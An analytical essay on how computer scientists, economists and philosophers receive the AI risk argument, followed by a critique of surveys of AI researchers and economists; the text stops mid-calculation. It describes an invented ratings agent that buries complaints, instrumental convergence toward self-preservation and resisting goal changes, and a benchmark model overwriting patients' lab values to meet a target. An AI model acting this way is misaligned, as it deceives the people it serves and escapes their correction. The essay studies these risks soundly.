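# How economists, computer scientists and philosophers received arguments about AI risk

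## The AI risk argument and its three vocabularies

The AI risk argument is that highly capable artificial intelligence systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people may be unable to stop them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of this worry before the technology existed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

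Wording could explain part of the difference in how the three fields received the argument. Advocates have presented it to computer scientists as a problem of faulty training objectives, to economists as a problem of incentives or of pricing a small chance of extinction, and to philosophers as premises and a conclusion. But these versions also make different claims, so researchers in a field who accept one version and reject another may be responding to the claims or to the wording.

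### The argument in four steps

Authors cut the argument into different numbers of pieces. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, need only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six. A version with four steps is long enough to show where the fields part company:

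1. AI systems become very capable. They make plans, act on them, and outperform people at work that brings influence, such as research, business strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that differ from the ones their developers or users intended.
3. Power and continued operation are useful for a great many goals, so systems with unintended goals tend to seek both.
4. People fail to correct the systems or shut them down in time, and lose control for good.

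Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend; a system with other goals is misaligned. Control is separate from alignment because developers might keep control of a misaligned system if their safeguards were good enough, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Unintended goals are therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe, and the argument also depends on its claim that attempts to correct the system would fail.

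An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but never regain any say over events can therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith separates the premise that AI systems would disempower humanity from the premise that this would be an existential catastrophe.

The middle of the argument depends mainly on two theses, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave both a standard wording. The orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, a very intelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis answers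 the natural objection that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he does not rely on it, because even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so nothing follows from it about which goals engineers will in fact produce.

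Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. An agent can do more for a future goal if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a later version with a new goal would stop working for the present one. In a single sentence, Bostrom claims that such means would help many agents and infers that many agents would pursue them, an inference philosophers have since disputed.

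Carlsmith's longer version includes premises that the four steps leave out. People would have strong incentives to build powerful planning systems, and an aligned system would be much harder to build than a misaligned one that still looked attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that caused, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the problem would grow until nearly everyone had lost power permanently. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply them. In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

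### One example told three ways

Suppose an online retailer tells an AI agent to raise its customer ratings, and scores the agent by the average on the company's review page. Of 100 customers, 80 are content and leave five stars, while 20 have had a bad experience and leave one star, so the average is 4.2. The agent learns to close complaints as resolved and to stop sending unhappy customers the review link, and 15 of the 20 never post. The average rises to 4.76, although no customer is better off. The agent would have had to turn 14 of the 20 into five-star customers to reach the same figure honestly, which requires refunds and staff time.

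A computer scientist sees the retailer's problem as a faulty reward. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores on its own actions, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. The retailer wanted satisfied customers but rewarded the agent for the average posted rating. The two roughly agree as long as unhappy customers post reviews, but they diverge once the agent can influence who posts. Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that a system finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the intended job. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In both cases, computer scientists can try a repair, such as counting the complaints that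 never reached the review page or varying the training cases, and then test again.

In these terms, the gap between intended and actual goals is easy to state and fairly easy to reproduce. But this description gives no reason why the system would resist repair. The retailer's engineers find the fault and fix it, and the agent has neither the motive nor the means to stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

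An economist sees the retailer's situation as a principal-agent problem with an incomplete contract. The problem is to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe or specify what they do. The ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, including hiding the review links. Real contracts fall short of this, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) finds that the reasons are much the same as for reward functions. Nobody can foresee every case, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes too much work. No court can verify some of the things that matter, just as no known technique can teach some of them to a machine.

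Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also carry over the result that when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, it can be better to weaken the reward for that task, because a strong reward draws effort away from the other. The retailer might therefore do best to put less weight on ratings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work as well as they do because law and custom fill the gaps. A new employee given the same vague instruction would usually know that burying complaints was unacceptable.

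The economist's version explains well why a wrong target survives, because fixing it is costly and the person who set it cannot see everything. But it assumes that someone can penalize the agent. An employer can dismiss a human agent and a court can fine one, whereas the AI risk argument ends with an agent that no one can penalize. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do discuss systems that might manipulate people or evade shutdown, but they call that part of their analysis more speculative because nobody knows how, or whether, such systems will develop. The economist's version also tends to assume a smaller loss. In the formal model in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the shared disaster destroys part of the economy's output and people go on consuming the rest.

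A philosopher sees a final goal that greater intelligence does not correct. A more capable version of the ratings agent would better understand what the retailer really wanted. If the orthogonality thesis is right, this need not change its goal, and might only help it predict when the retailer would interfere. Instrumental convergence implies that the agent will achieve its goal better if nobody discovers the missing links, switches it off or rewrites its instructions. The same reasoning would apply if its goal concerned grains of sand instead of ratings.

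That generality makes it easy to state the step from a wrong goal to a search for power, which is not easy to state in terms of a faulty reward or an incomplete contract. But the reasoning includes no account of how training would give a system such a single-minded goal, or how often. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would already be misaligned, but would come nowhere near disempowering anyone.

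Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives one of the more complete accounts of how suppressed complaints could lead to catastrophe. In his story, automated law enforcement lowers the number of complaints by suppressing them, companies raise measured profit by manipulating their customers, and people patch each measure until the job becomes too complex for them. He grants that for a time this would look much like corporate lobbying or an ordinary principal-agent problem. But training might also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well because a good score helps them gain influence. A retailer who watched only the review page could not tell such a system from one that hid complaints just for the rating. The key question is how often training would produce influence-seekers, and Christiano writes that he does not know. *Reframing AI Loss of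 Control* (2026) argues that part of the risk does not depend on the answer, because enough disruption could make people lose control without any AI system gaining it.

### What each field counts as good evidence

Machine learning researchers, the computer scientists who build or study systems trained on data, tend to ask for an experiment or a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a system. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule is the only way, or the easiest way, for an agent to meet a performance target. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. The database held 30 eligible patients and another 25 who were ineligible because their laboratory value of 10.5 was just above the cut-off of 10.0. One model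 labelled the 25 values probable data entry errors and overwrote them. Across twelve models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero to 62.8%. *EAIR* (2026), a test with simulated company agents, is even closer to the ratings story. Some of its agents have a target for customer satisfaction, which rises with the money they pay out. The cap on payments is in a handbook that an agent finds only by searching.

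Such results are good evidence that systems under pressure will break rules to do better on the measure. They are much weaker evidence for the argument's conclusion, and Li and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of incidents in real use. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that loss of control would require, such as deception and self-replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality of the evidence, not estimating a probability, and they considered only systems available up to mid-2025. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Anyone who waits for such a test will therefore find this argument less mature than arguments about simpler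 risks, however large or small the danger is.

Economists more often want a formal model and data to fit it. Pinter derives from stated assumptions that market prices can discourage AI agents from diverting resources, a result that the ratings example alone doesn't suggest. But Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values instead of estimating them from data.

Philosophers look for a valid argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and then for a counterexample to a premise. Cappelen and colleagues examine a valid argument that AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of its two premises must be false, and they identify four ways that could happen: scientific barriers, a ban on research, AI goals that do not lead to our destruction, or reliable means of detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Thorstad offers himself as a counterexample.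 Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. His example shows that an agent need not pursue a useful means at the expense of everything else it values, but a single case cannot show how common such restraint would be among AI systems.

These are tendencies, and people borrow freely from other fields. Thorstad, for example, included a small experiment in a philosophy paper. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused.

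### Framing, content and the rival explanations

The framing of an argument is the vocabulary, examples and form used to present it, while its content is what it claims. As a rough test, two versions differ in content if a person could accept one and reject the other without contradicting themselves, even if the versions sound alike.

The ratings agent's behaviour is plausibly an example of a single idea that goes by several names. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) note that people in economics, machine learning and ecology had each described how a measure goes bad once it becomes a target. It had been unclear whether the likeness was more than superficial, but they argue that one mechanism lies behind all the cases. They also say that the failure is often only partial. An economist can accept all this and still deny that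 a bad measure could lead to extinction, so agreeing that AI agents will game their targets does not mean accepting the AI risk argument. An author who replaces "extinction" with "lost output" has changed the argument's content.

The word "alignment" can also mean different things to different researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that AI safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system serves.

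Uptake, meaning any sign that a field has taken up an argument, is just as easy to misread. Researchers may believe the argument, give the problem priority, publish on it, collaborate on it or sign a statement about it, and they may do some of these without the others. Thorstad has written at length about the AI risk argument to reject the defences of one of its main claims. An economist may think a catastrophe very unlikely and still rank it high as a research topic because so much is at stake. An engineer may spend years on reward hacking simply because it spoils products.

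Suppose a survey found economists less worried than machine learning researchers. Framing might explain the gap, if economists had met the argument in unfamiliar terms. So might exposure, if they had hardly met it at all. The gap might also be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who answer a survey, attend an event or sign a statement differ from those who do not. Worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI, and people who expect great things of AI may be more likely to enter the field. Prior beliefs matter too, since someone who expects AI to remain narrow and to spread slowly through firms has reason to doubt the argument's opening claim however it is worded.

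A field may also resist the argument because its members can see where it is weak. If Thorstad is right that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fall short of what the argument needs, then style is not needed to explain philosophers' doubts. Rewording the argument would not overcome this kind of resistance, but a better argument would.

The available evidence differs in how well it can separate these explanations. A survey records what respondents believed when asked a particular question, and it can isolate the effect of wording only if researchers randomly assign different wordings. Experiments that randomly assign readings can show that a text changed minds, though usually among volunteers and soon after they read it. Published arguments and replies give reasons in full, but only from the few people who chose to write. Co-authorship shows who works together. Citations are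 harder to interpret because an author may cite a work to rebut it, and Roytburg and Miller set them aside as a noisy signal of how readers received a work. A signature on a joint statement shows that someone was willing to endorse its exact wording. The organisers chose that wording and often chose whom to ask.

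## What AI researchers say in surveys, and how the question changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of their field in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two conferences. The next, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had published in the previous year at one of six conferences and journals. About 20,000 researchers were invited in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven replied. AI Impacts also ran a round in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote that its results "should be out soon" in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja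 Grace, 2024?*, but the journal article published that October covers only the rounds up to 2023.

### A probability of extinction

In the survey's best-known question, respondents were asked what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...", and they could enter any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered. Since the lower half of the answers averages at most 5%, the upper half must average more than 27%. A headline that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction therefore leaves out how widely their answers vary.

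The question specifies no date or cause, and it counts extinction together with a future in which people survive without power. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen can answer 5% and still reject the AI risk argument, because that scenario doesn't require a system with unintended goals. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey emphasised extinction without specifying how it would happen.

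Grace and colleagues also asked for probabilities of outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

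Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts this, and Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. This objection has less force against the extinction question, which mentions only future AI advances, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can enter zero. But Dietterich also argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

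If researchers who find the questions alarmist tend to decline, as he did, the remaining answers overstate the field's worry. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that respondents were more junior as a result, and pointed out that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Selection could also bias the results the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

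To check whether the people who replied were representative, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many people who had not, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic groups had responded at similar rates. This is useful evidence against a lopsided sample, but researchers with the same demographic details can differ greatly in how much they fear extinction.

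Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. At a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the talks, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% partly to who chose to attend. The altered wording, the fixed answer bands and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

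### How far wording moves a forecast

Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of many questions. Their clearest result concerns when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such machines. The other half gave the chance of having them within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's, although someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both versions.

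The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger and harder to interpret. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two events look nearly identical, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference. Framing alone could explain it, but the questions also differed in other ways. Respondents answered the question about all occupations after estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Some may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks, in which case the two questions differed in content.

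The surveys are still useful for measuring change. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so changes in wording can explain little of any shift between rounds. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

Answers also depend on whether researchers judge an argument or make a forecast. One question set out the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and, in under five years, speed up technological progress more than tenfold. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Asked for forecasts, the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of dramatically faster progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 10%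 chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession by then. The shorter period accounts for some of the difference, so we can't tell from these figures how much the form of the question mattered. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they write that many in the field expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution because it will automate AI research.

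Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. Expert forecasts also vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave a 30% chance.

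Older surveys are hard to compare with these because they asked about other things. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in September and October 2019, and mainly asked whom they trusted to manage AI and which governance problems they thought most important. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% feared a "nuclear level" AI catastrophe, as Improve the News' *Survey* summarised it. That figure is the share of researchers who held the fear, not the probability they gave to a catastrophe, so the same group could also have a median estimate of 5%.

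### An open question about worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London avoided forecasts in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and for leaving no room for other ways of describing risk. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers on the preprint server arXiv. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. 5.3% of those invited (5,318 people) finished it, and the final data contain 4,260 responses.

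This sample is broader than that of AI Impacts because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 replies into categories by hand, placing some in as many as three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the impact on jobs with 7.1%, while existential risk came to 3.4%.

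The team's RAI UK summary for general readers is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That conclusion goes too far, because the question asked for only one worry and so can't show whether people who put misinformation first would put extinction second. Asking for one worry when there are dozens of possible ones also keeps every percentage low. Almost nine in ten replies didn't mention malicious use, the top answer, but that doesn't mean researchers are unconcerned about it.

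The result also depends on how the team drew its categories. It listed extinction separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The sample reply under disempowerment describes humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted together with extinction. Together, the five categories add up to at most 12% of replies, which is more than any single category in the table. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into a group with nearly 25% of replies. Even with all five categories counted, about seven in eight replies named something other than extinction, loss of control or unsafe advanced AI, so the survey is good evidence that few researchers put these first.

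Expectations about future AI explain some of the variation. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey left the term undefined, but it usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. In a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who doubt that AGI will be built have little reason to fear the risks it might bring, even if they know the arguments about those risks well.

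Only 9% of the respondents thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll. When they chose harms from a list, their top three matched the public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits. The optimists in the AI Impacts survey who gave disaster at least a 5% chance had a similarly mixed outlook.

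### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and estimates the response rate at 10%. The 111 respondents included academics, engineers and a few safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They rated nine statements, based on objections AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

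Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. On the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner.

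These clusters are groups of statements, and many people agreed with some statements from each. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

Field also asked how well respondents knew eight terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four terms came from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Among the safety terms were scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

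| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it, all respondents | Same, academics only | Know a fair amount or know it well, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% | not given |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% | not given |
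| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% | not given |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | not given |

The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes experts look less informed than they were. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is higher if anyone chose "heard of it", because the 63% in the table includes those people.

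Many of these experts were also unfamiliar with specialist terms from machine learning itself. For example, 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields or had only heard of them. People can also accept a claim without knowing its name. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

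### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with its premises. The main evidence is that people more familiar with "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in belief. Field calls the relationship strong in the paper's conclusion, but it is too weak to appear in Field's own diagram of linked beliefs, which leaves out correlations weaker than 0.25.

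Of the respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. If all 111 people answered, about 23 knew the term well or fairly well, so the 12-point difference amounts to about three of them. The gap was wider for scalable oversight. Of those who knew that term, 15% thought that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

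Belief may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. People who already worry about AI catastrophe have more reason to read the literature that uses these terms than people who find the idea silly. The survey measured familiarity and belief at about the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Field's attempt to change opinions with short readings had little effect, so it doesn't support the idea that a little more exposure would win sceptics over.

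The few safety researchers in the sample could also account for much of the correlation. They made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people out of 111. Their average ratings all match whole numbers divided by seven, so perhaps only seven of them rated the statements. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also know the vocabulary from their work.

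About seven safety researchers could account for nearly all of the −0.23 correlation between familiarity and the belief that the risks are overstated. For a rough estimate, suppose they are 8% of the sample and score 2.5 points higher than everyone else on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4, and that familiarity has no relationship with belief within each group. The groups differ by about 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, so the covariance between familiarity and belief is 0.08 × 0.92 × 2.5 × −1.7, or about −0.31. Dividing this by the standard deviations of the two ratings, 1.19 for belief (from the paper) and an assumed 1.3 for familiarity, gives a correlation of −0.20. Other guesses about familiarity would change this figure. The correlation among academics alone would be a better test, but Field does not give it.

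Selection could add to the effect. Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely. If sceptics who know the literature see little point in another survey about it, most of the well-informed respondents will be worried, and familiarity and concern will go together in the sample even if they do not among experts generally. Some philosophers, including Thorstad, are sceptics who know the literature.

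Unfamiliarity probably still matters for some researchers. Of the academics in the sample, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so few of them can have considered the published case for it and rejected it. But they may have good reasons of their own. One respondent wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives, and that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", meaning a system can have one without the other. This objection would not be answered by teaching the respondent the term "instrumental convergence", which is a claim about systems that already have goals.

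### Three answers from one researcher

Suppose a researcher who works on image recognition takes all three surveys. She thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will someday wipe out humanity or permanently deprive it of power, so she enters that figure for AI Impacts. She agrees with Field's statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because she thinks a 5% chance is more than enough to justify concern. When O'Donovan and colleagues ask what one thing worries her most, she writes "misinformation", which she sees every day and expects to get worse.

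Her answers are consistent because one concerns a probability, another a minimum level of attention and the third a ranking. She could also agree that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, if most of the estimates she hears are closer to 50%. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, but this makes her ranking irrational only if people should worry in proportion to expected deaths, and the survey did not ask for that. She may worry most about what is certain and close, or about what she thinks she can change.

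Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, more than half of the respondents thought that AI-driven misinformation warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and respondents broadly agreed that research on minimising the risks of AI should have higher priority. Both results are compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. On misinformation, respondents to this survey, which critics call alarmist, largely agreed with respondents to the survey designed to correct it.

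Surveys have also asked researchers about policy. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the University College London survey, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The two figures cannot establish that opinion hardened over two years of rapid progress, though it may have, because a researcher could oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown. A researcher could also want a slowdown because of misinformation or lost jobs rather than existential risk. Concern about existential risk does not always go with a wish for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely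 than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

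## What surveys show about economists, and what is missing for philosophers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction, but the most detailed survey of economists' views on advanced AI is about growth, jobs and inequality. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The paper usually combines the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

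Of the 69 economists, 24 came from a pool of people who write on the economics of AI and 43 from a pool who write on growth or technological change. The team also invited a third pool of well-known economists, including every winner of the Nobel prize in economics, but only two of them are in the sample. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger calls the 69 "leading economists", but 63% of them had never published in one of the top five economics journals. We can also learn little from this sample about economists who work on other subjects.

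Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. It took eight hours on average, which probably put off people with little interest in AI, even at $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups. They write that this had minimal effects, but it lowered one of the paper's main results, the economists' forecast of growth around 2050 under rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%.

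### Capable AI and ordinary growth

The survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can beat it, automated researchers can finish years of work in days or months, and AI agents can run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it.

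Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would pick each scenario as the best match. They then forecast economic outcomes, both taking everything into account and under each scenario. The probabilities below are averages and the growth rates are medians.

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Rapid progress only | US growth per year, 2045–49 | Same, if progress is rapid |
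|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.4% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62.0% | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55.0% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59.1% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 61.4% is consistent with their ordinary growth forecast, although Karger and colleagues see an apparent tension between the two. Most of the 61.4% belongs to the moderate scenario, in which the median economist expects growth of only 2.8%. Weighting the three scenario forecasts (2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%) by their probabilities gives 2.6%, almost exactly the overall forecast. It still needs explaining why the economists expect so little extra growth from AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

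Their written reasons mostly concern delay. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and economists expect firms to be slow to reorganise around AI. They also mention shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. They still foresee large changes. At 3.5%, growth would approach the rate of the post-war boom, and they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid. But no group forecasts growth close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible.

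### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Two economists may forecast different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separate these two sources of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are.

They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it does not. B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Neither is certain of these growth rates, so each has a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. If Y is growth, R is the scenario and I is the forecaster, the total variance is the sum of four parts:

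Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The first part is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known (0.47 in the example). The second is disagreement about growth within a scenario, such as A's 8% against B's 6% (0.19). The third is each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen (4.74).

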